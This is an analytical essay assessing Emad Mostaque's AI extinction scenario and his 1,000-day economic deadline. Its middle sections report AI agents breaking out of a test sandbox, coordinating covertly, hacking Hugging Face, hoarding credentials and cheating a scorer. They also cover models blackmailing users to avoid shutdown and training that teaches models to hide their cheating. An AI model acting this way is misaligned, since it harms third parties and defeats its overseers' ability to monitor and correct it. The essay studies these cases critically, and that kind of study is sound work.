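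Mostaque told Shapira that a model trained on 100,000 chips needs only about 100 to run. That ratio matters to his scenario because a rogue AI wouldn't have to repeat its own training. It would only have to find about 100 suitable chips that nobody was watching for each copy of itself. A model small enough for one graphics card could hide far more easily, but it would be weaker than the models defending against it.

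Mostaque's claim that the world already has enough computing power for superintelligence is also weaker than it sounds, because it would be true even if a superintelligence needed half the chips on Earth. The claim supports his argument that halting the construction of data centres is no longer enough, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could run on so few chips that nobody would notice.

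### Competence without genius

Mostaque doesn't think an AI needs Shapira's "thousand IQ" to defeat humanity. It only has to be "really competent and really persuasive".

His historical example is Nazi Germany. "Were the Nazis smarter than everyone else?" he asked Shapira, and answered that they had outcompeted others by turning themselves into a machine. Shapira objected that they had some of the best generals and technology of their day. The example is also awkward because the Nazis lost to people who were no cleverer on average but had organised themselves too. Mostaque's other example is Renaissance, the hedge fund of the mathematician Jim Simons, which he said returned 40 or 50% a year and could grow only as fast as it could find people good enough to work there. AI would remove that limit. But Renaissance hired many people with doctorates, so it is an odd example for the view that brilliance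 matters little.

Shapira thinks such comparisons miss the point. He imagined asking bonobos whether some other ape could be vastly more powerful than they are, and being told that a coalition of bonobos is very strong. The analogy explains why he wants to talk about raw intelligence, but it doesn't refute Mostaque, who claims only that AI doesn't need to be that far above us to be lethal. Shapira partly agrees. He told Mostaque he could believe that a clever hacker with a year to spare might take over the world by running many copies of the April 2026 models together.

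He also gave the best evidence that AI couldn't kill everyone yet, which is that humans could still turn the models off, however well they did in exams. If a government paid Anthropic a trillion dollars to turn off its programming agent, Claude Code, for a year, he said, Claude Code could do nothing about it.

Mostaque had little evidence on persuasion. He said that AI is "probably right now" more persuasive than a human, and described a film in which an AI judge displays a running percentage of how guilty it thinks the defendant is. An AI whose scores everyone trusted could steer a court or a parliament without arguing. He also imagined a network like Bitcoin that had an AI in charge and issued its own money, which in five to ten years might have the power of an Elon Musk or a Jeff Bezos. These are possibilities, and companies do take the general worry seriously. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon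 Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one of the company's newest models, assesses harmful manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, along with cyberattacks and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. But misuse means that a person uses the AI to manipulate others, while Mostaque's scenario needs an AI that persuades people for its own ends.

### The breach of Hugging Face

A much better demonstration of competence without genius came in July 2026, three months after the interview. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a model that could take actions on a computer, and a great many were running at once.

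OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, which the company used to measure how well its models could attack software. Each of its 898 tasks asks an agent to break into a program and bring back a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. No OpenAI model had ever answered 198 of the tasks correctly, and some tasks may have no known solution. The main model involved was an internal one, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. Because the company wanted to see what the models could do, it hadn't applied many of the safeguards that its customers' versions have.

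An agent stuck on one of these tasks found a way to leave messages for other agents inside a service they all used. OpenAI had shut down one such improvised message board a few days earlier, but its security team hadn't realised what it was. The agents again found a way onto the internet, shared it, and started dividing up the work. Some looked for security flaws, some looked for passwords, and some coordinated the rest.

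OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the research group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found in about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent got its answer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

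The damage was limited. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions. The agents reached internal credentials, one database and five customer datasets that seemed related to the test. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped, but Dubach points out that the agents may still have had the access to make them.

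OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed messages between agents in May, and that the company missed several other signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

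This strongly supports Mostaque's view that ordinary ability becomes dangerous when an AI never tires and can work with many copies of itself. Neither account suggests that the agents were far cleverer than a good human hacker. There were a lot of them, they kept going, and each could build on what the others had found. Mostaque had told Shapira in April that people were only beginning to see what a swarm looks like, and some of these agents called themselves a swarm.

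The swarm was also rather bad at pursuing its goals. Agents got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to stop. Their efforts to deceive the scorer were pointless because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent got its answer. Most of the agents already had the right code, and OpenAI says they gained nothing from anything else they did.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which scans the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company improved the system after the incident using what it had learned from it, so a new attack would be harder to spot than this one.

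### Do AIs try to stay alive?

Mostaque's scenario centres on an AI's drive to survive, and he has a logical argument for why it would have one. Suppose somebody builds an AI whose only goal is to seek the truth. It can't do that while it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. The same is true of almost any other goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gathering resources.

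The argument is a good one for an AI that pursues a single goal consistently over a long time. Whether current models do this is an empirical question, and Mostaque gave Shapira several examples meant to show that they are heading that way.

One was a report, which he believed came from Alibaba, that an AI had diverted computing power during training to mine cryptocurrency "so it could persist itself". He immediately added, "I don't know if that's true or not." An AI in training will try many things its makers didn't ask for, and mining is one way to turn spare computing power into money. To show that the AI wanted the money in order to survive, researchers would need its written reasoning or evidence that it spent the proceeds on keeping itself running, not just a record of the mining.

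Another was a GPT model that kept opening a calculator to add one and one. As Shapira retold it, training had rewarded the model for using the calculator, so it did sums behind the scenes that nobody needed. The example shows a reward producing behaviour that its designers didn't want, and it supports Mostaque's remark that "we don't really know what goes on in here", but it has nothing to do with survival. Shapira, playing devil's advocate, pointed out that the model was still very useful and made money, so perhaps these are minor faults that developers can fix as they go.

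Mostaque relied most on Anthropic's safety reports, in which he sees models becoming more evasive as they become more capable. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, a set of 2025 experiments in which models from across the industry would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. This is much closer to his scenario than the calculator is. But the researchers had invented the situations, and Anthropic described similar behaviour in its Claude 4 model as rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models. The model also nearly always described openly what it was doing. The four new failures the paper adds are sabotaging code, helping with fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. These are worrying in a model that works unsupervised, but none is obviously an attempt at self-preservation.

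Tests of Google's models also give mixed evidence. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3.1 than in versions 3.0 and 2.5, which fits the trend Mostaque describes. But sabotage became less common when an automated investigator removed phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the instructions, so some of it may have been the model playing a role that the wording suggested. That is only partly reassuring, because sabotaging an employer's work does damage even if the model is playing a role. Models also behave differently when they suspect a test, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

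Training can lead a model to hide what it is doing even if it has no wish to escape. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures that Google published in October 2026 from a small training run, not part of any product, in which the training put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, words to do with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention that it was cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

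Training penalized honesty about cheating, so this model became less honest about it. That explains its behavior without supposing that it had a secret plan. Mostaque's argument is weaker if concealment doesn't prove a survival drive, but it gains some support from the fact that developers can accidentally teach a model to conceal things. Such concealment would weaken the reasoning monitors on which OpenAI now relies. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which people discovered only after its release because no test for it existed at the time.

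There is also reassuring direct evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

The agents at OpenAI are harder to classify. They didn't seem to try to preserve themselves. Greenblatt describes agents recruiting "sacrificial" peers, which deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Yet some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords because these might be useful to the group. This is a kind of instrumental convergence, in which the agents gathered resources for the group rather than protecting themselves, and their goal was only to pass a test.

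### How deep does safety training go?

Mostaque compares AI models to graduates with multiple personality disorders who have been trained to behave in public. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text by every kind of person, so it can imitate almost anyone. Its developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. He thinks this training only covers up the other characters. He said you can tell a model to be Hitler or Mother Teresa, and it will play either.

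As evidence, Mostaque cites a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. He told Shapira that he hadn't seen a single model last more than a few hours against Pliny. If that is right, safety training has never yet held up against a determined expert. But a jailbreak that gets reliable help with a weapon is far more dangerous than one that gets a model to swear. Google's Argon report therefore rates jailbreaks by severity, separately for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm.

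Jailbreaks also differ from the failure in his scenario, because a jailbroken model does what a person asks when it should refuse, while the AI in the scenario does something nobody asked for. They are therefore strong evidence that bad people will be able to misuse AI, but weaker evidence that an AI will turn on everyone by itself. Still, they suggest that a model's good behaviour is easy to dislodge, and something other than a human expert might dislodge it.

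In the Hugging Face breach, for example, one agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped after writing in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as though it had received permission, though no human had tricked it. OpenAI concludes that its agents don't reliably distrust goals they get from other agents.

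Other agents behaved well under the same pressure. Some read the message board, wrote that the activity was unethical and took no part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another told it not to. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. So the training had some lasting effect, although about 700 agents joined the attack.

OpenAI later tested its usual protections and found that, with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. This is probably the most useful number for judging Mostaque's claim, and both sides can use it. It shows that safeguards work very well, at least against this behaviour. But most of the improvement came from what surrounds the model, and Mostaque had said in April that the system prompt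 (the developer's standing instructions to a model) might suppress the bad personalities without removing them. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, can leave those instructions out.

A hundredfold reduction may not be enough, either, when agents share what they learn. As a crude estimate, it would have cut the 700 agents that joined the attack to seven. Most of the damage at Hugging Face began when one or two agents discovered something that hundreds of others then used.

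Mostaque exaggerates when he says that developers teach most models "no values whatsoever". Anthropic trains Claude on a long statement of how it should act and why, which the company calls a constitution. It is unclear how well such lessons carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested this on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved a model's score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

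Safety training seems to go deeper when it explains the reasons than when it drills the right answers, which is more or less what Mostaque means when he complains that models go to school but have no home. The result is hopeful, but the experiment was limited and didn't test whether the lessons would survive a long, frustrating task among hundreds of other agents, the situation in which OpenAI's models misbehaved. OpenAI is now training its models for that situation too, by rewarding them when they recognise that a task is impossible and stop.

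### How dangerous are the present models?

Before the breach, METR had assessed whether AI agents inside the leading companies could escape human control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down, but it expected that robustness to increase substantially in the coming months.

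The events of July fit this description quite well. The agents began as part of an authorised test, so they weren't rogue from the start, but their joint project went on for more than a week without OpenAI knowing. Once the company understood what was happening, it began shutting down the test runs. Neither OpenAI nor Greenblatt reports any sign that the agents resisted.

Any of the four companies could have silently withdrawn from METR's work, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but the public has to take some of the evidence on trust.

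Anthropic has also become less confident about its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating had risen to "low" by the following August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later and much longer report. Evan Hubinger was one of the internal reviewers of the 2025 report, but his much higher estimate of the chance of extinction is about future AI, not the models in that report.

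Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from several claims, each of which lowers the risk a little. The company thinks its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely to be severely and broadly misaligned without anyone having noticed. It also thinks its safeguards would probably prevent most of the resulting catastrophes. The report lists limitations, including that the models' hidden abilities might be stronger than the company believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

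METR checked this reasoning in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was low. This is their best guess, and they base it mainly on the models not being capable enough to do more harm. They give less credit to the safeguards or alignment training, and call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

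For Mostaque this may be the most important judgement of the year. If today's models are safe mainly because they can't yet cause a catastrophe, that protection disappears as they improve, whereas trustworthiness instilled by developers might carry over to later models. This supports his worry about the future, but not the idea that the models of 2026 could already carry out his scenario.

### From cheating on a test to killing everyone

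Several parts of his scenario have now happened in some form. Models have broken out of test environments, recruited each other, gathered resources and concealed what they were doing. The later steps, which are different in kind, have not happened.

An AI could escape its developer's control by copying its own weights to an outside computer. OpenAI says that its agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, but doesn't mention any agent copying itself out. Ronacher, who doesn't expect extinction, thinks we are nowhere near a world where an agent hacks into the infrastructure it needs to survive. He admits that it is possible, and suggests that the main obstacle is how carefully the companies guard their models as intellectual property. Mostaque has no faith in that protection. He told Shapira that security in the labs is terrible and that we must assume the best models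 are already in North Korea, China and Russia. He offered no evidence for this, but if he is right, people have already stolen the best models, which would no longer need to escape from the labs on their own.

Mostaque cites Stuxnet as a precedent for software that spreads out of control, but he gets much of its history wrong. He called it an Iranian virus that ended up in German reactors, and said Germany shut off its nuclear plants because of it. Stuxnet was a weapon against Iran's uranium centrifuges, and experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. In the autumn of 2010, a few months after researchers discovered Stuxnet, its parliament voted to let the reactors run longer. The government reversed course after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. Stuxnet did spread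 to many computers its makers had no interest in, even though it had no intelligence, but it did little harm outside its target.

An escaped AI would then have to decide to kill people. None of the cases he cites involves an intention to harm humanity, or even much interest in humans. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the July attack only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they tampered with records. In one of the worst examples, an agent proposed a malicious software change under a misleading description. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and Hugging Face happened to be in the way. Mostaque would say that this is how it would happen, since the AI he describes doesn't hate people either. But deciding that everyone has to die is very different from ignoring someone's property rights.

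An AI that feared being switched off could hide, make itself too useful to turn off, bargain, or take control and leave people alive instead of killing everyone. Mostaque says killing everyone would be the only way to prevent a rival, but an AI that could kill eight billion people could presumably also guard the world's chip factories. Greenblatt himself has guessed that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction only about a quarter of the time.

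At present, an AI would also need people to run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips. If it killed them tomorrow, it would stop working soon afterwards. When Shapira suggested that the AI might plan to bring humans back one day, Mostaque asked, "Why would it need humans?" But an AI that cared above all about its own survival would have to wait until robots could do all of that work, and Mostaque himself guesses that robot production is still a few years away from even a hundred million a year.

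That is less comforting because AIs are not good at working out what is in their interest. The agents at OpenAI spent days breaking into another company's servers to pass a check that their scorer never performed.

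## Where do the 1,000 days come from, and when do they end?

The thousand days come from *The Last Economy*, the book Mostaque published in August 2025. If they began on the day it came out, they end in mid-May 2028. The number is his own estimate, for which he shows no calculation.

### A deadline for choosing

Mostaque explains the number in the book's introduction, which is online as Intelligent Internet's *The Thousand-Day Window*. He calls it "a deadline for meaningful choice", not for apocalypse. In his account, AI is changing the rules of the economy, and people can still decide who will own the machines and how everyone else will live, but only until the change becomes irreversible. He puts this period at "roughly one thousand days", allows that it could be 800 or 1,200, and rules out 10,000.

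In Intelligent Internet's release announcement, *The Last Economy*, Mostaque writes that "in the next thousand days or so" intelligence becomes abundant and human thought loses its value. Here the thousand days are the time until that event, rather than the time left to act, as in the other text. The two may coincide. In May 2028 anyone will be able to see whether companies still pay people to think, but it will be much harder to tell whether society has just lost its last chance to choose, because choosing too late and choosing badly could lead to the same result.

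Mostaque illustrates the point of no return with a pot of water. You can turn down the heat before it boils, he says, but afterwards it becomes steam whatever you do. In fact, water stops boiling soon after you turn off the stove, and boiling it all away takes more than five times as much heat as bringing it from freezing to boiling. Economies may well have points of no return, but Mostaque doesn't say which decision becomes impossible after the 1,000 days.

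### Land, labour, capital, intelligence

Mostaque calls the event the intelligence inversion. In the book's first chapter, *The Intelligence Inversion* (Intelligent Internet), he argues that the main source of economic value has changed three times and is now changing for the fourth. For ten thousand years it was land. Steam power and factories made organised labour more important, and then machines and software moved the value to capital. Around 2000, capital became less physical. Kodak employed 170,000 people in 1998, while Instagram had thirteen employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars in 2012.

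After each change, people moved to work that the new source of value still needed. Farm workers went into factories, and later generations went into offices. Thinking stayed scarce because it happened only in human heads, but an AI model can be copied. Mostaque therefore sees "nowhere left to pivot". He considers whether people could move into creative work, care or the supervision of AI, and rejects all three. He writes that an AI-generated song has topped the streaming charts, that patients in blind studies were happier with AI therapists, and that AI systems already train other AI systems.

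He also describes what he calls the metabolic rift between people, who have to eat, sleep and live somewhere, and AI, which needs only electricity. This is the best part of the argument, because it answers the usual reassurance from economists. They argue from comparative advantage that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything, since computing power is limited and its owners would save it for the most valuable tasks. But nothing guarantees that the remaining tasks would pay enough to live on. After tractors arrived, there were still plenty of jobs a horse could do, but few paid enough to cover the cost of feeding it.

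The argument is much weaker on physical work. "When hands became obsolete, we pivoted to our minds," Mostaque writes, but electricians, nurses and cooks still need their hands. If AI took over every desk job by May 2028, the people it displaced could look for physical work until robots arrived in large numbers, although wages would fall as more people competed for it. His account of displaced factory workers is also inconsistent. Ford's River Rouge plant went from 100,000 workers in 1930 to 6,000 in 1990, and he writes that the missing 94,000 "found no jobs". Later in the chapter, he says that people in their position became knowledge workers. The later account is closer to what happened, since American employment more than doubled over those sixty years.

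Mostaque also claims that the value of human thinking will fall below zero. In an interview with Tom Bilyeu, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World* (2025), he says that a person on a team of AIs would be its weakest member. But a worker's value is negative only if the team does worse with them than without them, even when they work for free. This can happen. For example, a chess player who overrules a modern chess program usually plays a worse move. In the book, however, Mostaque supports the claim by comparing a worker's salary, office space and sick days with an AI's fees, which only shows that the person costs more.

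Mostaque thinks cheap intelligence should be good news, but he sees a problem that he calls the abundance trap. Most people earn their income by selling scarce work, so a service that becomes nearly free makes its users richer and its providers poorer. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, gives the example of an AI doctor that offers better frontline advice at a thousandth of the price. Patients everywhere would benefit, but human doctors would lose their livelihoods. Gross domestic product (GDP) reflects the lost fees but not most of the gain in health, which is why Mostaque wants governments to stop using it to guide policy.

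He would count intelligence, networks and diversity as capital, along with material goods. He multiplies the four instead of adding them, so a society with none of one kind scores zero however much it has of the others. His example of too little diversity is the potato famine.

### Three futures, with nobody extinct

Mostaque thinks only three arrangements can last once the old economy fails. He describes them in Intelligent Internet's *The Three Futures*, the book's sixteenth chapter.

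- **Digital feudalism** is what happens if nobody acts. By 2030 a handful of corporations own the main AI models, and everybody else lives on a basic income that keeps them "housed, fed, and subscribed". He expects it to feel pleasant.
- **The great fragmentation** comes from fear. Each country or bloc builds its own AI in secret and trusts no one else's, and by 2028 the internet has split into several.
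- **Human symbiosis** is the future he wants. Everyone has an AI agent of their own, intelligence is common property, and new kinds of money help to share out the gains.

Mostaque admits that of a hundred possible timelines, "the vast majority" end in feudalism or fragmentation. He says symbiosis would have to start in a few cities, companies or networks and spread because others copied their success, the way the Renaissance spread from Florence.

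Feudalism is a plausible default, but some of Mostaque's own evidence counts against it. If free models keep catching up with the best ones as fast as the small one he described to Shapira, a company can monopolise any given level of ability for only about a year. It could still control the customers, the data and the computers, and his argument relies more on those. His list of future rulers is also already a little dated. He predicts five "digital duchies" and names Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which now make two of the strongest families of models.

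Mostaque's reason for expecting exactly three futures is also unclear. He compares society to a very cold liquid that can only freeze into certain crystals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book on his newsletter senecaeffect, the chemist Ugo Bardi calls this vocabulary "wallpaper". He argues that complex systems under stress tend to overshoot and then fall faster than they rose, so collapse belongs on the list. His review doesn't prove that this economy will collapse, but he is right that the crystal analogy doesn't rule it out. Two of the futures could also exist together, with American corporations ruling one bloc and the Chinese state another.

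Extinction isn't on the list either. "In the long run, we're all alive, but economically irrelevant," Mostaque writes in the introduction, though by his own account he had put P(doom) at 50% well before then. The book is also hard to reconcile with his statement to Shapira that there isn't much between doom and utopia, because feudalism and fragmentation are both in between and he thinks they are by far the likeliest outcomes. If half of all futures end in extinction and, say, nine-tenths of the others end in feudalism or fragmentation, symbiosis has a 5% chance. He hasn't drawn that conclusion, and he may think of extinction and the economy as separate subjects.

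### Is there a calculation behind the number?

Mostaque calls the thousand days a "professional estimate" that comes from watching the "exponential curves of AI capability, cost, and adoption". To derive a date from a curve, he would have to say what the curve measures, what level counts as the end, and when the curve will reach that level. He does none of this in the introduction, in the chapters on the inversion and the three futures, or in the epilogue. Bardi complains that the whole book has "no model behind it".

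The 1,000-day deadline does have a theory behind it, which Mostaque calls intelligence theory. He told Labenz that the systems that last are the ones that model the world most accurately while using few resources to think and learn. Labenz objected that a rock can last a thousand years without predicting anything, and Mostaque replied that the theory covers only systems that act and adapt. He concludes that AI will outcompete people because it builds better models of reality. That might be right, but it is only a claim about who wins, not when. The announcement promises proofs, data and code for the theory in later stages, but none of these would produce a date unless they included a measurement of how fast AI is spreading.

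Mostaque comes closest to giving a speed in the first chapter, where he says this inversion is happening a hundred times faster than any before it. He says the age of labour lasted two centuries, and a hundredth of that is two years, or 730 days, which is close to his range. But he also says the photography industry vanished in less than a decade during the third inversion, and a hundredth of a decade is about five weeks, so the factor of a hundred looks like a figure of speech.

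Another possible origin is ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, so its thousandth day was 26 August 2025, within a week of the book's publication. That September, Mostaque told Labenz it was "just over 1000 days since ChatGPT". He may have looked ahead by the same number of days. This is a guess, but it would explain why he chose such a round number. In the epilogue, Intelligent Internet's *The Thousandth Day*, he tells readers that "The number no longer matters", whether they are on day fifty or day five hundred.

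### Counting the days

Mostaque doesn't give a start date for the countdown in the book, and says only that the clock began before the reader opened it. The publication date is the natural choice. eReaderIQ, an e-book price tracker, lists the Kindle edition under 21 August 2025, and some other listings have the following day. Counting from 21 August, the 1,000 days end on 17 May 2028, and Mostaque's range of 800 to 1,200 days runs from 30 October 2027 to 3 December 2028.

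The table below applies the same arithmetic to later statements, most of them by interviewers or in publicity.

| Date | Days left | Whose words | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2025 | 1,000 | Mostaque, in the book | 17 May 2028 |
| 16 September 2025 | 1,000 | Tom Bilyeu, interviewing him | 12 June 2028 |
| November 2025 | 1,000 | title of a podcast episode | about August 2028 |
| 5 January 2026 | 1,000 | publicity for Digital Disruption | 1 October 2028 |
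| 13 April 2026 | about 800 | description of Into the Impossible | 21 June 2028 |
| 21 April 2026 | under 1,000 | Shapira, introducing him | before 15 January 2029 |
| 9 July 2026 | 1,000 | Mostaque, to Julian Issa | 4 April 2029 |

In the January row, the phrase "within the next 1,000 days" comes from Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Emad Mostaque Discusses*, and the date comes from the listing for Digital Disruption's *AI Will End Human Jobs* (2026).

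As of 5 December 2026, 471 of the 1,000 days have passed and 529 are left. The number left would be between 329 and 729 across his full range.

In the publicity, the deadline slipped because people kept saying "a thousand days" for months after the count began, but it is harder to show that Mostaque's own estimate has moved. The "800 days" of April 2026 was off by only about five weeks, and Shapira's "less than one thousand" was still true. Only the July remark, which comes from a montage of clips at the start of the interview, falls outside the range in the book. In the transcript by CEO Interviews, it follows a question about what he fears most, but a montage can join a question to words from elsewhere in the conversation. He might have been quoting his own book. If he meant a thousand days from that July, he had postponed the deadline by almost eleven months since the count began.

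### How fast is thinking getting cheaper?

Cost is the easiest of his three curves to check. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Mostaque told Shapira that the price per token is dropping "by ten, a hundred times per year".

Taken literally, a tenfold fall in price each year is far too fast. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token fell by more than 90% between 2023 and June 2026. At ten times a year, it would have fallen by 99.9%. A tenfold fall over three years means that prices slightly more than halve each year. Labenz's comparison of list prices gives about the same rate. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 when it first sold access to the model in 2020, and $1.25 for GPT-5 in 2025, which is 48 times less.

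But GPT-5 is a much better model than GPT-3, so list prices understate the change. Mostaque's argument depends on the price of a fixed level of ability, which the research group Epoch AI measured in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). The price of matching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. Mostaque's range fits these figures well. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

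A whole job can still get more expensive while tokens get cheaper, because an AI agent working for hours uses far more of them than a chatbot answering a question. Fortune also reports that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calls this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Mostaque is aware of the objection, and told Shapira that the number of tokens needed for a piece of work is collapsing too. He said the software company Cursor had used three billion tokens to build a web browser of three million lines, and that a year from now it would take three million tokens. That can't be right for a program of the same length, because a line of code is roughly ten tokens, so just writing out three million lines would take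 about thirty million.

He thinks an AI double of an office worker will cost ten dollars a month, which is his most concrete price prediction. He finds it hard to use more than a billion tokens a day himself. At GPT-5's input price, that many would cost $37,500 a month, and the price would have to fall 3,750-fold to reach ten dollars. A typical office worker's double would need far fewer tokens. If it used a hundredth as many, the price would have to fall about 38-fold. That would take less than two years if prices fell tenfold a year, but almost five at the rate list prices have been falling. So his timing is reasonable if companies are content with the ability of last year's models at this year's prices, but too early if the job needs the newest model.

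Price may not be the main obstacle anyway. In the first chapter, Mostaque compares a typical American writer, who earned about $35 an hour in early 2023, with GPT-4, which could produce a 750-word draft for about six cents. If the writer took an hour over it, GPT-4 was already nearly 600 times cheaper, and a further fall in price could save at most six cents a draft. Employers kept paying writers, so something other than price must have kept them from switching, presumably quality and trust.

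Mostaque's better argument for speed is that models go from not quite good enough to better than a person, and companies can then use them immediately on computers they already own. He told Labenz about an MIT study in which 95% of corporate AI projects had failed, and blamed the failures on the previous generation of models, then six months old. That may have been right in September 2025, but the same explanation is always available, so it becomes less convincing each time a better model arrives and the projects still fail.

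### His later dates, and other people's

In the book, Mostaque predicts that the economy will break long before machines surpass people in general, and his later dates mostly keep to that order. He expects cognitive work to lose its value around 2028. In July 2026 he placed AGI three to four years away, in 2029 or 2030. He told Shapira in April that superintelligence was five to ten years off, or 2031 to 2036. CEO Interviews also quotes him as saying in July that democracy is in "its final decade or two" and that AI will run every country within forty years at most.

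It seems odd for office work to become worthless a year or two before AGI, if AGI means AI that can do most of that work. Mostaque partly explains this in his conversation with Labenz, where he distinguishes cooks, who follow recipes, from chefs, who invent them. He thinks most paid work is like the cook's, so an AI that reliably follows instructions can upset the economy before it invents anything.

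Other forecasts give much later dates for what sounds like the same event. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Among those who assumed this would happen within the century, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates are much closer to the 10,000 days Mostaque rules out, which would end in January 2053 if counted from the book's publication, than to his 1,000 days.

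The institute's milestone is stricter than his. AI could make most office work nearly worthless without beating the best tenth of judges or diplomats, and falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the milestone. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about fully automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. The same researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, so a good many of them took a date close to Mostaque's seriously.

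The panel also answered before the events of the second half of 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. In September 2025 Mostaque was impressed that an AI agent had worked for three hours on a website for his textbook. A year later, dozens of agents under one researcher took eleven days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though the estimate relies on ratings by its own models.

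A forecaster who saw all this should probably bring the date forward, though perhaps not as far as 2028. Mostaque expected the cooks to change the world before the chefs, but in mathematics the chefs came first. An AI can attempt a proof or a program thousands of times and keep what works, because a computer can check the proof and programmers can run tests on the code. Few offices have a similar way to check a sales pitch or a personnel decision.

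## Are jobs disappearing as he predicted?

American companies are hiring fewer office workers, as Mostaque said they would, but the rise in unemployment he expects hasn't started. When he spoke to Shapira in April 2026, the latest US unemployment rate was 4.4%, and by November it had fallen to 4.0%.

### The 6.4% forecast

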